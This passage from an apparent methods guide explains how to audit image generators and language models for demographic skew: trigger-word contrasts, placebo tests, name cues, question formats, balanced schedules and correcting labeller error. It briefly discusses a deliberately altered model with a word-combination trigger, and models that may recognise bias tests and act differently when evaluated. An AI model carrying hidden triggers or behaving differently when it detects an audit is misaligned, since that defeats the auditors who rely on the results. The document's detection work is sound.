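The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Rates can't exceed 100%, so when two words each have a strong effect, their combined effect may be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Log-odds, which statisticians often use for rates, have no such ceiling, and on that scale the interaction between "professor" and "cinematic" is close to zero. Both scales lead to the same conclusion here, but when they disagree, the auditor should report both results.

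### Prompts that differ in more than the trigger

The four cells isolate the trigger only if the prompts are otherwise the same, but Naseh and colleagues' prompts differed in other ways. GPT-4 wrote all the prompts containing both trigger words because the researchers couldn't find enough real ones, while the prompts with one word came partly from collections of real users' prompts. The prompts with neither word apparently came from a general benchmark, which includes many scenes without people.

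In the unaltered model, the share of images with a woman rose from 6.4% with neither word in the prompt to 14.7% with "professor". This is probably because a prompt about a professor nearly always produces a person, while a prompt about a teapot does not. An auditor who overlooked that difference might interpret the increase as a skew toward women.

Subtracting the unaltered model's results removes much of this problem, because both models received the same kind of prompts in each cell. The 59.9-point difference on prompts with both words is therefore sound evidence of a skew. The interaction estimate is less certain, because it compares cells with one another. For example, if the alteration works better on GPT-4's prompts than on real users' prompts, the effect of combining the two words will seem stronger than it is.

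A better design starts from a single prompt and changes only the words under test. One of Naseh and colleagues' own prompts, "Cinematic image of a professor at a lab", gives these four:

- "Image of a person at a lab"
- "Image of a professor at a lab"
- "Cinematic image of a person at a lab"
- "Cinematic image of a professor at a lab"

The auditor repeats this with many scenes and averages the results. Replacing "professor" with "person" also removes any suggestion of age and education, so the auditor still needs the reference model even when the prompts match closely.

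Audits of decisions about people can have the same flaw. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, used language models to write neutral résumés and add demographic details to them. They describe changing one trait at a time, but each of their nine variants changes two to four. The variant that moved candidates furthest in the ranking described an older woman with a disability. Their comparison can't show whether her age, her sex, her disability or some combination was responsible.

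### Synonyms, near misses and placebo contrasts

Once a word has shown an excess effect, testing synonyms helps identify the trigger. If "lecturer" has the same effect as "professor", the model is probably reacting to the topic, and if it has none, the model is probably reacting to the word itself. Auditors can also test near misses, which are prompts that change one part of the suspected trigger, so the skew should disappear. If the suspected trigger is "doctor" combined with "reading", the auditor could try a doctor writing or a nurse reading. If the skew appears there too, the trigger is broader than the auditor thought.

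Synonyms can have their own effects, so they need the same subtraction as the trigger. In Balestri's audit, GPT drew men in 63.7% of images for "a person" and 92% for "an individual", even though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. But Girrbach and colleagues varied the opening of their prompts between "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague", and found that the choice caused no significant skew.

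A placebo contrast compares prompts whose outputs should not differ systematically, to measure how often the audit gives a false positive. In the strictest version, the auditor runs the same prompt in two separate batches and treats one batch as if it contained the trigger. Any difference must come from chance, the labelling or a change in the service between the batches. At the usual 5% significance level, about 5 of 100 such contrasts should look significant. If 20 do, the test is too lenient and its positive results can't be trusted.

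Another kind of placebo adds an arbitrary word with no obvious link to gender or race. Such words may still have real effects, so they show how much an ordinary change of wording affects the model's output. When Balestri replaced "a person" with "someone", the share of men in GPT's output fell by 36 points. A 10-point effect from a suspected trigger would therefore be unremarkable in that model, even if it were statistically significant. The effect of a suspected word should be unusually large compared with the effects of a few dozen arbitrary words.

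The résumé audit by Yashwant and colleagues compared its nine demographic variants only with the original neutral résumés. Each variant moved candidates by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in a ranking of 100, and the researchers flagged the one with the largest movement. But a language model had rewritten the résumés for each variant, and rewriting could change a candidate's rank even without a demographic detail. A second neutral rewrite would have shown how much of the movement came from rewriting alone.

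The audit by Yashwant and colleagues also shows the danger of judging a variant by a fixed threshold instead of comparing it with the neutral version. One test measured whether the ranking put qualified candidates near the top, with 0.80 as the passing score. It flagged two demographic variants, which scored 0.793 and 0.780. The neutral résumés also failed, with a score of 0.786, which was lower than that of one flagged variant. Yashwant and colleagues recognise that the neutral result reflects the quality of the ranking, not bias.

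### Fixing the test in advance

An auditor could report several correct figures from the professor data. The altered model's rate rises by 61.5 points when both words are added. The excess over the unaltered model's rise is 59.3 points, the excess over the average single word is 26 points, and the interaction is −7 points. An auditor who chose among these figures after seeing them could present the pair of words as a strong composite trigger or as no composite trigger.

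Before generating any images, the auditor should choose one primary test and record it, along with the outcome, prompts, models, number of images and size of effect that would matter. The test should measure the excess effect of the pair if the question is whether users who type both words get skewed pictures, or the interaction if the question is whether the skew depends on the combination.

Yashwant and colleagues set their thresholds before computing results and warn against "threshold-shopping", which means adjusting the thresholds afterwards until the verdict looks right. Auditors may be tempted to choose words the same way. An auditor who tests 20 harmless words at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Reporting only the word that triggered the alarm would present a chance result as a real effect.

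The auditor can still explore the data after fixing the primary test. If an unexpected word seems to have an effect, the auditor can report it as a lead and then make it the primary test on newly generated images.

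## Writing prompts that do not create the result

When auditors write a prompt, they choose how to signal a person's group, what to ask about that person, and whether to present them alone or beside others. A poor choice on any of these can create a gap between groups or hide one. Nearly all the evidence comes from audits of decisions about people, in which a name usually signals the group.

### What a name signals besides race

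Social scientists have long argued over how to interpret a gap in callbacks between names. An employer who passes over Lakisha Washington may be reacting to her race, but may also assume that she is poorer or younger than Emily Walsh. In that case the gap is real, but race alone doesn't explain it.

Names also differ in how clearly they signal race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with various first names. Respondents recognised Black names as Black 75% of the time, and 82.5% when the name came with a surname common among Black Americans. The mother's education made a bigger difference. Respondents recognised names typical of the least educated Black mothers 92% of the time, but those typical of the most educated only 60% of the time.

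Auditors face a trade-off because the names that signal race most clearly also tend to come from less educated families. In New York birth records, about 92% of boys with each of the names DaQuan and Jabari had Black mothers, but only 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'. If replacing DaQuan with Jabari shrinks a gap, the reason may be that employers care about class or that they didn't realise Jabari is Black.

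People infer social class from names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys in which Americans guessed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. In another survey, respondents who were told how much education the person had still placed people with Black names in a lower class, though the difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

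Names suggest age and nationality too. *What Age Is in a Name?* (Johfre, 2020) found that people guessed an average age of 67 for Deloris and 16 for Cayden. The Black names from the 2004 résumé experiment sounded younger than the White ones, which could have widened or narrowed the callback gap. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023), respondents thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names.

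Other researchers doubt that these associations affect audit results. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred social class from the names. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, reanalysed a large audit of legislators and found that the class signals in names did not predict who received a reply.

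Both sides can be right, because people may draw a conclusion from a name without acting on it. A legislator answering a letter has little reason to care about the sender's income, but a lender has a strong one. The objection therefore matters less when readers have little reason to act on what they infer, or when the application states the facts they would otherwise guess. It also matters less if the auditor only wants to know how people with such names fare, since a real applicant named Lakisha faces all of these assumptions at once.

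The usual remedy is to use several names per group and choose them using people's ratings of the names. With one name per group, an auditor can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of that name. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides race ratings for 1,000 first names and ratings on 26 other traits for 336 of them. An auditor can use these ratings to pick Black and White names that suggest a similar class, or use many names and check whether the gap varies with the class ratings. Matching isn't always possible, though. None of the 228 names that Johfre tested suggested someone both old and Black.

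### Cues that a model may miss

People's ratings of a name don't show what a model infers from it. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three language models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law. They signalled the user's race with a first name, an African American dialect, a record of earlier conversations or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". They also asked the models to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The models labelled the users meant to be Black as Black in the following shares of cases.

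| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | almost never |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

The ranges for first names come from three different lists. Even with the best list, GPT-5.2 was much worse at guessing race than the people in Gaddis's survey were with first names alone, though the comparison is rough because the models could decline to guess. When an audit based on names finds no gap, the model may be treating the groups alike, or it may not have connected the names with a race.

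Asking a model to guess the user's group isn't a sufficient check either, because a cue can change the answers even if the model never names the group. OLMo-2 never labelled a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect shifted its answers more than it shifted those of the other two models. The rewritten prompts also had simpler sentences and different vocabulary, which may explain the shift.

The three lists of names shared few entries but changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation between the effects of Black names and White names was also about 0.99. Most of the change therefore probably came from adding a note with the user's name, whatever the name was, so the agreement between lists is only weak evidence that the choice of list hardly matters.

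The kind of cue matters much more. Tonneau and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and topic, and in eight of them at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users while another showed a disadvantage. An auditor using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap in 32% of cases and the gender gap in 23%. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and reporting each result separately instead of averaging them.

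Using several cues in the same prompt gives a stronger signal but makes the result harder to interpret. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases to 2,484 anonymous résumés. They might describe the applicant as "decisive" in the male version and "empathetic" in the female version. Five models each played two kinds of recruiter, and in all ten combinations the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%.

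Some of that gap came from the adjectives. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions and varied only the name, title and pronouns. The male details detectably raised the estimate in four of eight combinations of model and recruiter, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap. Changing only the descriptions raised the estimate in all eight. An auditor who attributed the full gap to gender would have wrongly included the effect of adjectives such as "decisive".

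A plain statement of race avoids most of these problems, but few real applications contain one, and a model may answer more carefully when it sees one. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested for such an effect by giving models the same medical cases with the patient's race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. In four open models, neither version produced a racial or sex difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the study used only two names per group and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong painkillers.

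### Rating, deciding and ranking

The question asked after the application can affect the result as much as the demographic cue. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models assess 600 invented requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants.

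Lukk argues that such reversals explain why earlier audits of the same models disagreed. In 2024, for example, Nghiem and colleagues found that two models preferred women's names when choosing among job candidates but assigned women lower salaries when considering candidates one at a time. Rozado (2026) similarly reports that models favoured women's names in pairs of résumés but came closer to equal treatment when they assessed each résumé separately.

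In Lukk's own data, only Asian claimants had a significant advantage in one format and a significant disadvantage in the other, and their advantage was barely significant. In the rankings, Black claimants had no detectable disadvantage, and the small disadvantage for Hispanic claimants could have been chance.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five current models. They took 12 applications from each field and submitted each under 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Depending on the request, the models rated an application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications, with ties allowed.

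They planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones in the ratings, about half of Lukk's figure, and their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower.

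The result is evidence against a large, general reversal, but it doesn't refute Lukk's finding. The main test, which Vohra and Ravikiran fixed in advance, concerned Black job applicants, although Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The corresponding test for Asian job applicants showed no reversal either, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out one as large as Lukk reported. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original requests to their five models, the differences were in the same direction as Lukk's, though both could have been due to chance. They used planted disparities and equivalence bounds to establish how large an effect they could have missed.

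The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues seems to conflict with this result. Nine of its 13 newer models significantly favoured Black-named candidates. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

The three audits differ in many ways besides the format.

| | Lukk | Vohra and Ravikiran | Gao and colleagues |
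|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Charitable aid | Hiring, lending, triage | Hiring |
| Question | Rate, rank or divide money | Rate, say yes or no, or rank | Say yes or no |
| Applications | 75 written templates | 12 per field | Profiles for 6,006 job postings |
| Names | 40, from Elder and Hayes | The same 40 | Lists from earlier résumé experiments |
| Role given to the model | None | None | Hiring manager |
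| Black applicants compared with White | 0.09 points higher in ratings, no clear difference in rankings | No difference that survived correction | From 2.1 percentage points worse to 3 points better, depending on the model |

The question format can't explain every disagreement. Both hiring audits asked Qwen3.5-397B yes-or-no questions. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black candidates by 1.04 percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran found an average disadvantage of 0.2 points for Black candidates across the five models they tested, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.5-point disadvantage to a 0.2-point advantage.

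The applications may be a better explanation. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the application is near the borderline. Gao and colleagues found that newer models gave the two candidates in a pair different answers in 2.3% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Among thousands of postings, some applications will be near the borderline for any model, but with only 12 résumés, a model might rate every one as clearly good or clearly bad, whatever the name. The lists of names and the instruction to act as a hiring manager could also have contributed, and only an audit that changed them one at a time could separate their effects.

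The estimates are much closer than the reported conclusions, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a finding. When models rated applications one at a time, Black applicants scored slightly higher than White ones in Lukk's data and in all three fields that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, although the difference in triage was close to zero. Lukk reported a significant advantage, while Vohra and Ravikiran reported that none of the differences they found was significant after correction.

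Even with the same candidates and models, a gap can appear in one kind of output and not in another. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, salary estimates were consistently higher for men, but the job recommendations included only slightly more managerial posts for the male versions. An auditor should therefore request the same kind of output as the company that uses the model. If companies use the model in several ways, the auditor should test each one and report the results separately.

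### The order of the candidates

Ranking adds another problem, because the order of the list affects the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the same candidate ranked 0.11 places higher when listed first. In standardised units, this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings, though the margin of error is too wide to show that position matters more. Even so, if an auditor always listed the White-named candidate first, the advantage of that position would look like a racial gap larger than the one Lukk found for Asian claimants.

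The remedy is to put each group in each position equally often. Randomizing the order of each list also works on average, but in a small audit one group can still come first more often by chance.

### When employers and models notice the audit

An employer who realises that an application is fake may behave differently from usual. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* (Balfe, Button and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can happen when researchers send the same recipient more than one message from members of an uncommon minority. Recipients who rarely hear from such a group may find two messages suspicious. Detection made the measured discrimination smaller than it really was. Sending each recipient only one message lowers the risk, but researchers then can't compare how the same recipient treats different groups.

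Models show a similar pattern when an audit puts matched applications side by side. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several people in need. When the requests were identical except for names suggesting different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

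Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious comparisons as bias tests, but also that equal shares may simply be the right answer to identical requests. The $121 probably overstates the bias because it averages the gaps regardless of direction, so random variation adds to it instead of cancelling out. Requests about different situations produce plenty of this variation, which equal splits eliminate. Lukk's design did not include a placebo in which all the names came from one group, which would have shown how much of the gap was chance.

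Vohra and Ravikiran included placebos and asked the models what each request was for. In a new session, they showed a model the request it had answered earlier. One version of the question offered five possible purposes, including a test of fairness, and another let the model answer in its own words. The models identified the request as a fairness or bias test in the following shares of cases.

| How the four applications differed | Multiple choice | Own words |
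|---|---|---|
| Only in names suggesting different races | 100% | 89% |
| Only in a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| In quality, with names suggesting different races | 70% | 2% |
| In quality, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question is misleading because it suggests the answer. In the last row there was no demographic difference, yet the models chose the fairness option 74% of the time. An auditor who saw only the 70% in the row above would conclude that the disguise had failed. When the models answered in their own words, they almost never mentioned fairness for those lists. These answers may understate how often the models noticed something, since a model could notice it and not mention it. Neither question shows whether the model suspected the same thing while ranking the applications.

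Models may treat matched applicants equally for reasons other than recognizing the test. The models in this audit gave tied ranks to all the applications that differed only in race, but also to those that differed only in a hobby. Because the instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, a tie was a sensible answer even for a model that had not recognized the test. Either way, comparing otherwise identical applications side by side reveals almost nothing about how the model would treat applicants who differ in other ways.

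The simplest precaution is to send one application per request, as Gao and colleagues did. No model in the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran spontaneously described a single application as a fairness test. Separate requests work for image prompts too, if the generator keeps no memory between them. A provider might treat known auditors differently from ordinary users, and careful wording can't prevent that.

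### Varied prompts and balanced schedules

To study ranking, an auditor needs to send applications in lists rather than one at a time. The applications in each list should differ in realistic ways, and the auditor should arrange the lists so that no group gets the better applications or the better positions. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with a schedule called a Graeco-Latin square. The small example below uses four applications, A to D, and four groups.

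| List | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, White | B, Black | C, Hispanic | D, Asian |
| 2 | C, Asian | D, Hispanic | A, Black | B, White |
| 3 | D, Black | C, White | B, Asian | A, Hispanic |
| 4 | B, Hispanic | A, Asian | D, White | C, Black |

Each list looks like an ordinary set of applicants. Across the four lists, every group appears once with each application and once in each position, so a group's average rank can't depend on application quality or order. In a full audit, the auditor would repeat the pattern with different names and applications.

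This disguise reduces precision because differences between the applications add noise. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 150 such lists to all five models and got a margin of error of about 0.11 places for the gap between Black and White applicants. Adding another 600 lists reduced the margin to about 0.05.

A schedule can also look balanced when it isn't. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions in two ways to test whether wording affected the ratings. With one rewording, Black job applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, a far larger gap than any they found with the original instructions.

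The gap came from how names were paired with applications, not from the wording. To save requests, the researchers had paired each application with only some of the names, and the schedule stepped through the names and the applications at intervals with a common factor. As a result, certain applications kept receiving names from the same groups, and Black names were assigned weaker applications. Under the original wording, the applications assigned to Black names had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those assigned to White names.

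When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. They repeated the test with every group assigned equally often to each application and again found almost no effect. An auditor can catch this mistake before sending any requests by counting how often each group appears with each application. This check is especially important for smaller follow-up tests, which often use only part of a schedule that was balanced as a whole.

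## Labelling the people and outcomes in generated material

After the generator answers the prompts, the auditor has to label each output, for instance as "woman", "man" or "unclear". Human and model labellers all make mistakes. Most mistakes only make a skew look smaller, but a trigger that makes outputs harder to label can make a skew appear where none exists.

### What a label means for a person who doesn't exist

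A generated person has no true gender, race or age. An audit can measure only how the person looks to others, so Balestri treats a classifier's labels as perceived traits rather than facts about identity. A labeller is accurate if it agrees with what human viewers see or, in some tests, with the group specified in the prompt.

Image audits work better for gender, age and race than for traits that are harder to see. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes. A neutral prompt leaves a trait open, and two explicit prompts specify the stereotypical trait or its opposite. Two vision-language models labelled images from the open model Qwen-Image as showing one trait, the other or neither. For disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status, they labelled 72% to 96% of the neutral images "neither". A low rate of stereotypes for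 these traits therefore doesn't show that the generator avoids stereotypes.

### People, classifiers and vision-language models

Human raters set the standard for a correct label, but they often disagree. Twelve volunteers rated how strongly 300 of Dai and colleagues' images showed a stereotype, and the correlation between two volunteers' ratings averaged 0.65. They agreed much less about disability than about gender. Two models' scores for the same images correlated better with the volunteers' average ratings, at 0.76 and 0.78, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

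Raters should see neither the prompt nor another labeller's answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether language models recommend items that exist, used a form that showed the human labeller a model's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls the human's answer towards the model's.

Face classifiers are faster and cheaper than human annotators. FairFace and DeepFace assign a gender and race to a face, and CLIP can do the same by measuring which of several descriptions fits an image best. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) tested all three on 1,832 generated faces, taking the correct labels from prompts that named the group, such as "a group of three Black women". *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared automated labellers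 with ten human annotators on 1,000 generated images.

| Labeller | Test | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 1,832 faces | 99.7% | 95.7% | not tested |
| CLIP | 1,832 faces | 99.9% | 95.3% | not tested |
| DeepFace | 1,832 faces | 92.7% | 87.7% | not tested |
| CLIP | 1,000 images | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| InternVL, a vision-language model | 1,000 images | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
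| InternVL after training on FairFace's photographs | 1,000 images | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

CLIP's accuracy on race differs by 24 percentage points between the two tests. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön gave CLIP cropped faces and excluded images with the wrong number of people. A prompt that names a group may also produce unusually typical faces that are easy to label. A published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how a labeller will perform on another audit's images.

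The three labellers that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested also agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is reassuring, but labellers trained on similar photographs can make the same mistakes.

DeepFace, which did worst on the 1,832 faces, was used by Balestri and also by Gupta and Brown. Gupta and Brown checked it by having one person label 50 of their 8,100 images, and the labels matched in 48. With only 50 images, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 99.5%, and two mismatches are too few to show whether DeepFace misreads women more often than men. They acknowledge that the check was small and had only one reviewer.

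Vision-language models can follow an instruction to label the main person in a picture. Luo and colleagues chose one partly because ordinary face classifiers can confuse that person with a background crowd. But these models may also base their answers on the surroundings. When Dai and colleagues showed two models an image of a woman in an office with hunting trophies, both scored it 4 out of 5 for a masculine stereotype, while the human average was 0.42.

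Forcing the labeller to choose a gender makes this mistake more likely. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) used images of faceless figures in 15 occupations, with no visible sign of gender, and asked models to guess "male or female". Any consistent answer must come from the setting. An auditor can use such images as a placebo test of the labeller. If it calls every faceless firefighter a man, it will exaggerate a male skew among firefighters.

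Errors in race labels often favour the larger categories. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two models labelled 73% to 84% of Southeast Asian faces in real photographs as East Asian. An audit that used either model as the labeller would largely miss a trigger that replaced East Asian people with Southeast Asian people.

### Measuring skin tone

Skin-tone scales avoid racial categories. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types. It was originally developed to classify how skin, mainly White people's, reacts to the sun, so it distinguishes dark tones poorly. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers the range better.

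Balestri measured skin tone with software that used the brightest part of the background to correct for coloured lighting, then selected the skin, excluding the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. The software grouped the remaining pixels by colour, averaged the largest groups and matched the result to the nearest tone on each scale.

DeepFace labelled nearly everyone from both models as White, but skin tone differed between the models. On the Monk scale, where higher numbers mean darker skin, the average score for the prompt "a person" was 5.1 for Gemini and 3.5 for GPT.

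Lighting, the camera and the background can still shift a skin-tone measurement by more than one Monk point. Women's skin also measured darker than men's in Balestri's images, perhaps partly because the colour correction can't remove blush and other warm make-up. A trigger such as "glamorous" could therefore seem to darken skin when it has only added make-up.

### Labelling text

Gender is often explicit in text. If a model writes a profile of one nurse and calls the nurse "she", the label is clear. But a program that only counts pronouns will make mistakes, because "she" may refer to a patient. "They" needs its own category because it may mean several people, a non-binary person or someone whose gender is unspecified.

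Names are weaker evidence. An auditor can look up how often parents of each group chose a name, but Gaddis's surveys showed that people often don't connect a name with the group that uses it most. The auditor should set a cut-off in advance and label names below it "unclear".

To compare described traits, the auditor can list words such as "decisive" and "empathetic" before seeing the outputs and count how often each appears. Word counts would include "not very decisive" as a use of "decisive", so auditors often use a language model instead, which can also score sentiment. The auditor can test this scoring model by changing only the group named in a text and scoring it again. If the score changes, the scoring model has added its own skew.

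Scores from different judges aren't interchangeable, so the same judge should score every version of a prompt. On the same neutral images, one of Dai and colleagues' judges gave an average stereotype score of 3.22 out of 5, and another gave 1.65.

Decisions are the easiest outcomes to label. A program can read a yes-or-no answer, a rank or a salary with almost no error, as long as hedged answers and refusals have their own categories.

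### Agreement between judges and across seeds

The two main judges in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, gave the same label to 77% of images and opposite traits to only 0.8%. Yet Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of neutral images and GPT-5.4 in 37.0%. Both rates are high partly because Dai and colleagues selected scenes in which Qwen-Image tended to draw the stereotype.

The judges differed mainly in how often they answered "neither", which Qwen3-VL did for 42.0% of neutral images and GPT-5.4 for 59.6%. Each judge chose the stereotype for 91% of the images to which it assigned a trait. An auditor who changed judges halfway through could therefore mistake the difference in "neither" rates for a 15-point skew.

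The images also vary by seed, the number that sets the generator's random starting point. Dai and colleagues measured how far each scene leaned towards the stereotype, and the results from two single seeds correlated at only 0.62. Averaging three seeds raised the reliability to 0.83. One image per prompt is therefore a poor basis for judging which individual prompts are skewed.

### How labelling errors shrink a skew

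Suppose that every person in the images looks like either a woman or a man. Sensitivity is the share of women whom the labeller labels as women, and specificity is the share of men whom it labels as men. If π is the true share of women, the observed share includes the correctly labelled women and the mislabelled men:

*observed share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)*

Rearranging gives a form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also uses for language-model judges:

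*observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π + (1 − specificity)*

If the labeller is equally accurate with and without the trigger, the last term is the same in both groups and disappears when the auditor subtracts one share from the other:

*observed shift = true shift × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

With sensitivity and specificity both at 95%, the multiplier is 0.9, so a true shift of 3 percentage points appears as 2.7. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the measured shift, so the audit needs about 23% more images (1 ÷ 0.9² ≈ 1.23). The required sample grows quickly as labeller accuracy falls, as these figures for a base rate near 50% show.

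| Sensitivity and specificity | A 3-point shift looks like | Extra images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.94 points | 4% |
| 95% | 2.7 points | 23% |
| 90% | 2.4 points | 56% |
| 80% | 1.8 points | 178% |

Even a mediocre labeller can detect a very large skew. If Gupta and Brown's images were actually split evenly between men and women, DeepFace would have had to mislabel more than half of the women as men to produce their figure of 76.4% men. They make the same argument for trusting their main result despite the small check.

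### How a trigger can create a false skew

The calculation changes if the trigger affects the labeller's accuracy. Suppose the word "cinematic" makes the lighting darker without changing who appears. Half of the people in both groups of images are women. The labeller's specificity stays at 95%, but its sensitivity falls from 95% to 90% in the darker images.

Without the word, the observed share of women is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 50% = 50%. With it, the share is 0.90 × 50% + 0.05 × 50% = 47.5%. The audit reports a drop of 2.5 points that never happened. In general, when the true share doesn't change:

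*false shift = π × change in sensitivity − (1 − π) × change in specificity*

A larger sample makes this problem worse because the false shift stays at 2.5 points while the margin of error shrinks, so it will be statistically significant in a big enough audit. The same fall in sensitivity can also hide a real effect. If "cinematic" raised the true share of women from 50% to 52.9%, the observed share would stay at 50%.

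Subtracting a reference model's result removes the false shift only if the word affects labelling equally in both models and their shares of women are similar. In Balestri's audit, women made up 93.7% of the people in Gemini's output and 29.4% of those in GPT's. If labelling sensitivity fell by 5 points for both models, the observed shares would fall by 4.7 and 1.5 points, leaving a false difference of 3.2 points after subtraction.

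### Correcting for known errors

An auditor who knows the error rates can work backwards from the observed share:

*corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, showed how much it matters for image generators. They paid people to label about 20,000 generated images and compared those labels with the output of several classifiers. In one set of faces, 64.2% were women. The estimate was 61.0% using a classifier with about 97% average accuracy, and 53.2% using one with 86% accuracy. After correction, the estimates were 63.8% and 63.6%.

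Teo and colleagues derived their correction from their own statistical model, but for a single share the correction is the same formula. They also noted that some earlier papers claimed fairness improvements smaller than these measurement errors. That criticism is a little harsh, because an error that affects both generators equally mostly cancels when a researcher compares them.

Their method measures the classifier's accuracy on real photographs and treats it as known. They found this accuracy to be a good approximation of the classifier's accuracy on their generated faces. Later researchers applied the correction to language models that judge text. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) added a confidence interval and a method for choosing which examples people should label to narrow it.

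The correction can fail badly when the error rates are uncertain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one set of films was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Reusing error rates measured on another generator is also risky, because the labeller may behave differently on the new generator's outputs.

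### Checking the labeller with and without the trigger

The auditor should measure the labels' sensitivity and specificity separately for outputs with and without the trigger, because a single overall accuracy figure can't reveal a false shift caused by the trigger. When testing a pair of words, the auditor should measure both in all four cells. At least two people should label a random sample from each cell, with the images mixed together and the prompts hidden. If the error rates differ, the auditor can correct each cell with its own rates.

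*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) checked a face classifier under neutral prompts and prompts for six emotions. Its attractiveness classifier mislabelled 23% of female faces and 9% of male faces, so a prompt that changed only the gender balance could also appear to change attractiveness. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) also measured the accuracy of three gender classifiers separately for prompts with positive and negative traits.

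These checks need more images than auditors usually label. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90%, an auditor needs about 430 images of women in each condition. If half of the images show women, that means labelling about 860 per condition. In a small audit, it may be simpler to have human labellers label every image. If the apparent skew is 40 percentage points, a much smaller check is enough, because only a very large change in accuracy could explain it.

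### Refusals, missing faces and unclear labels

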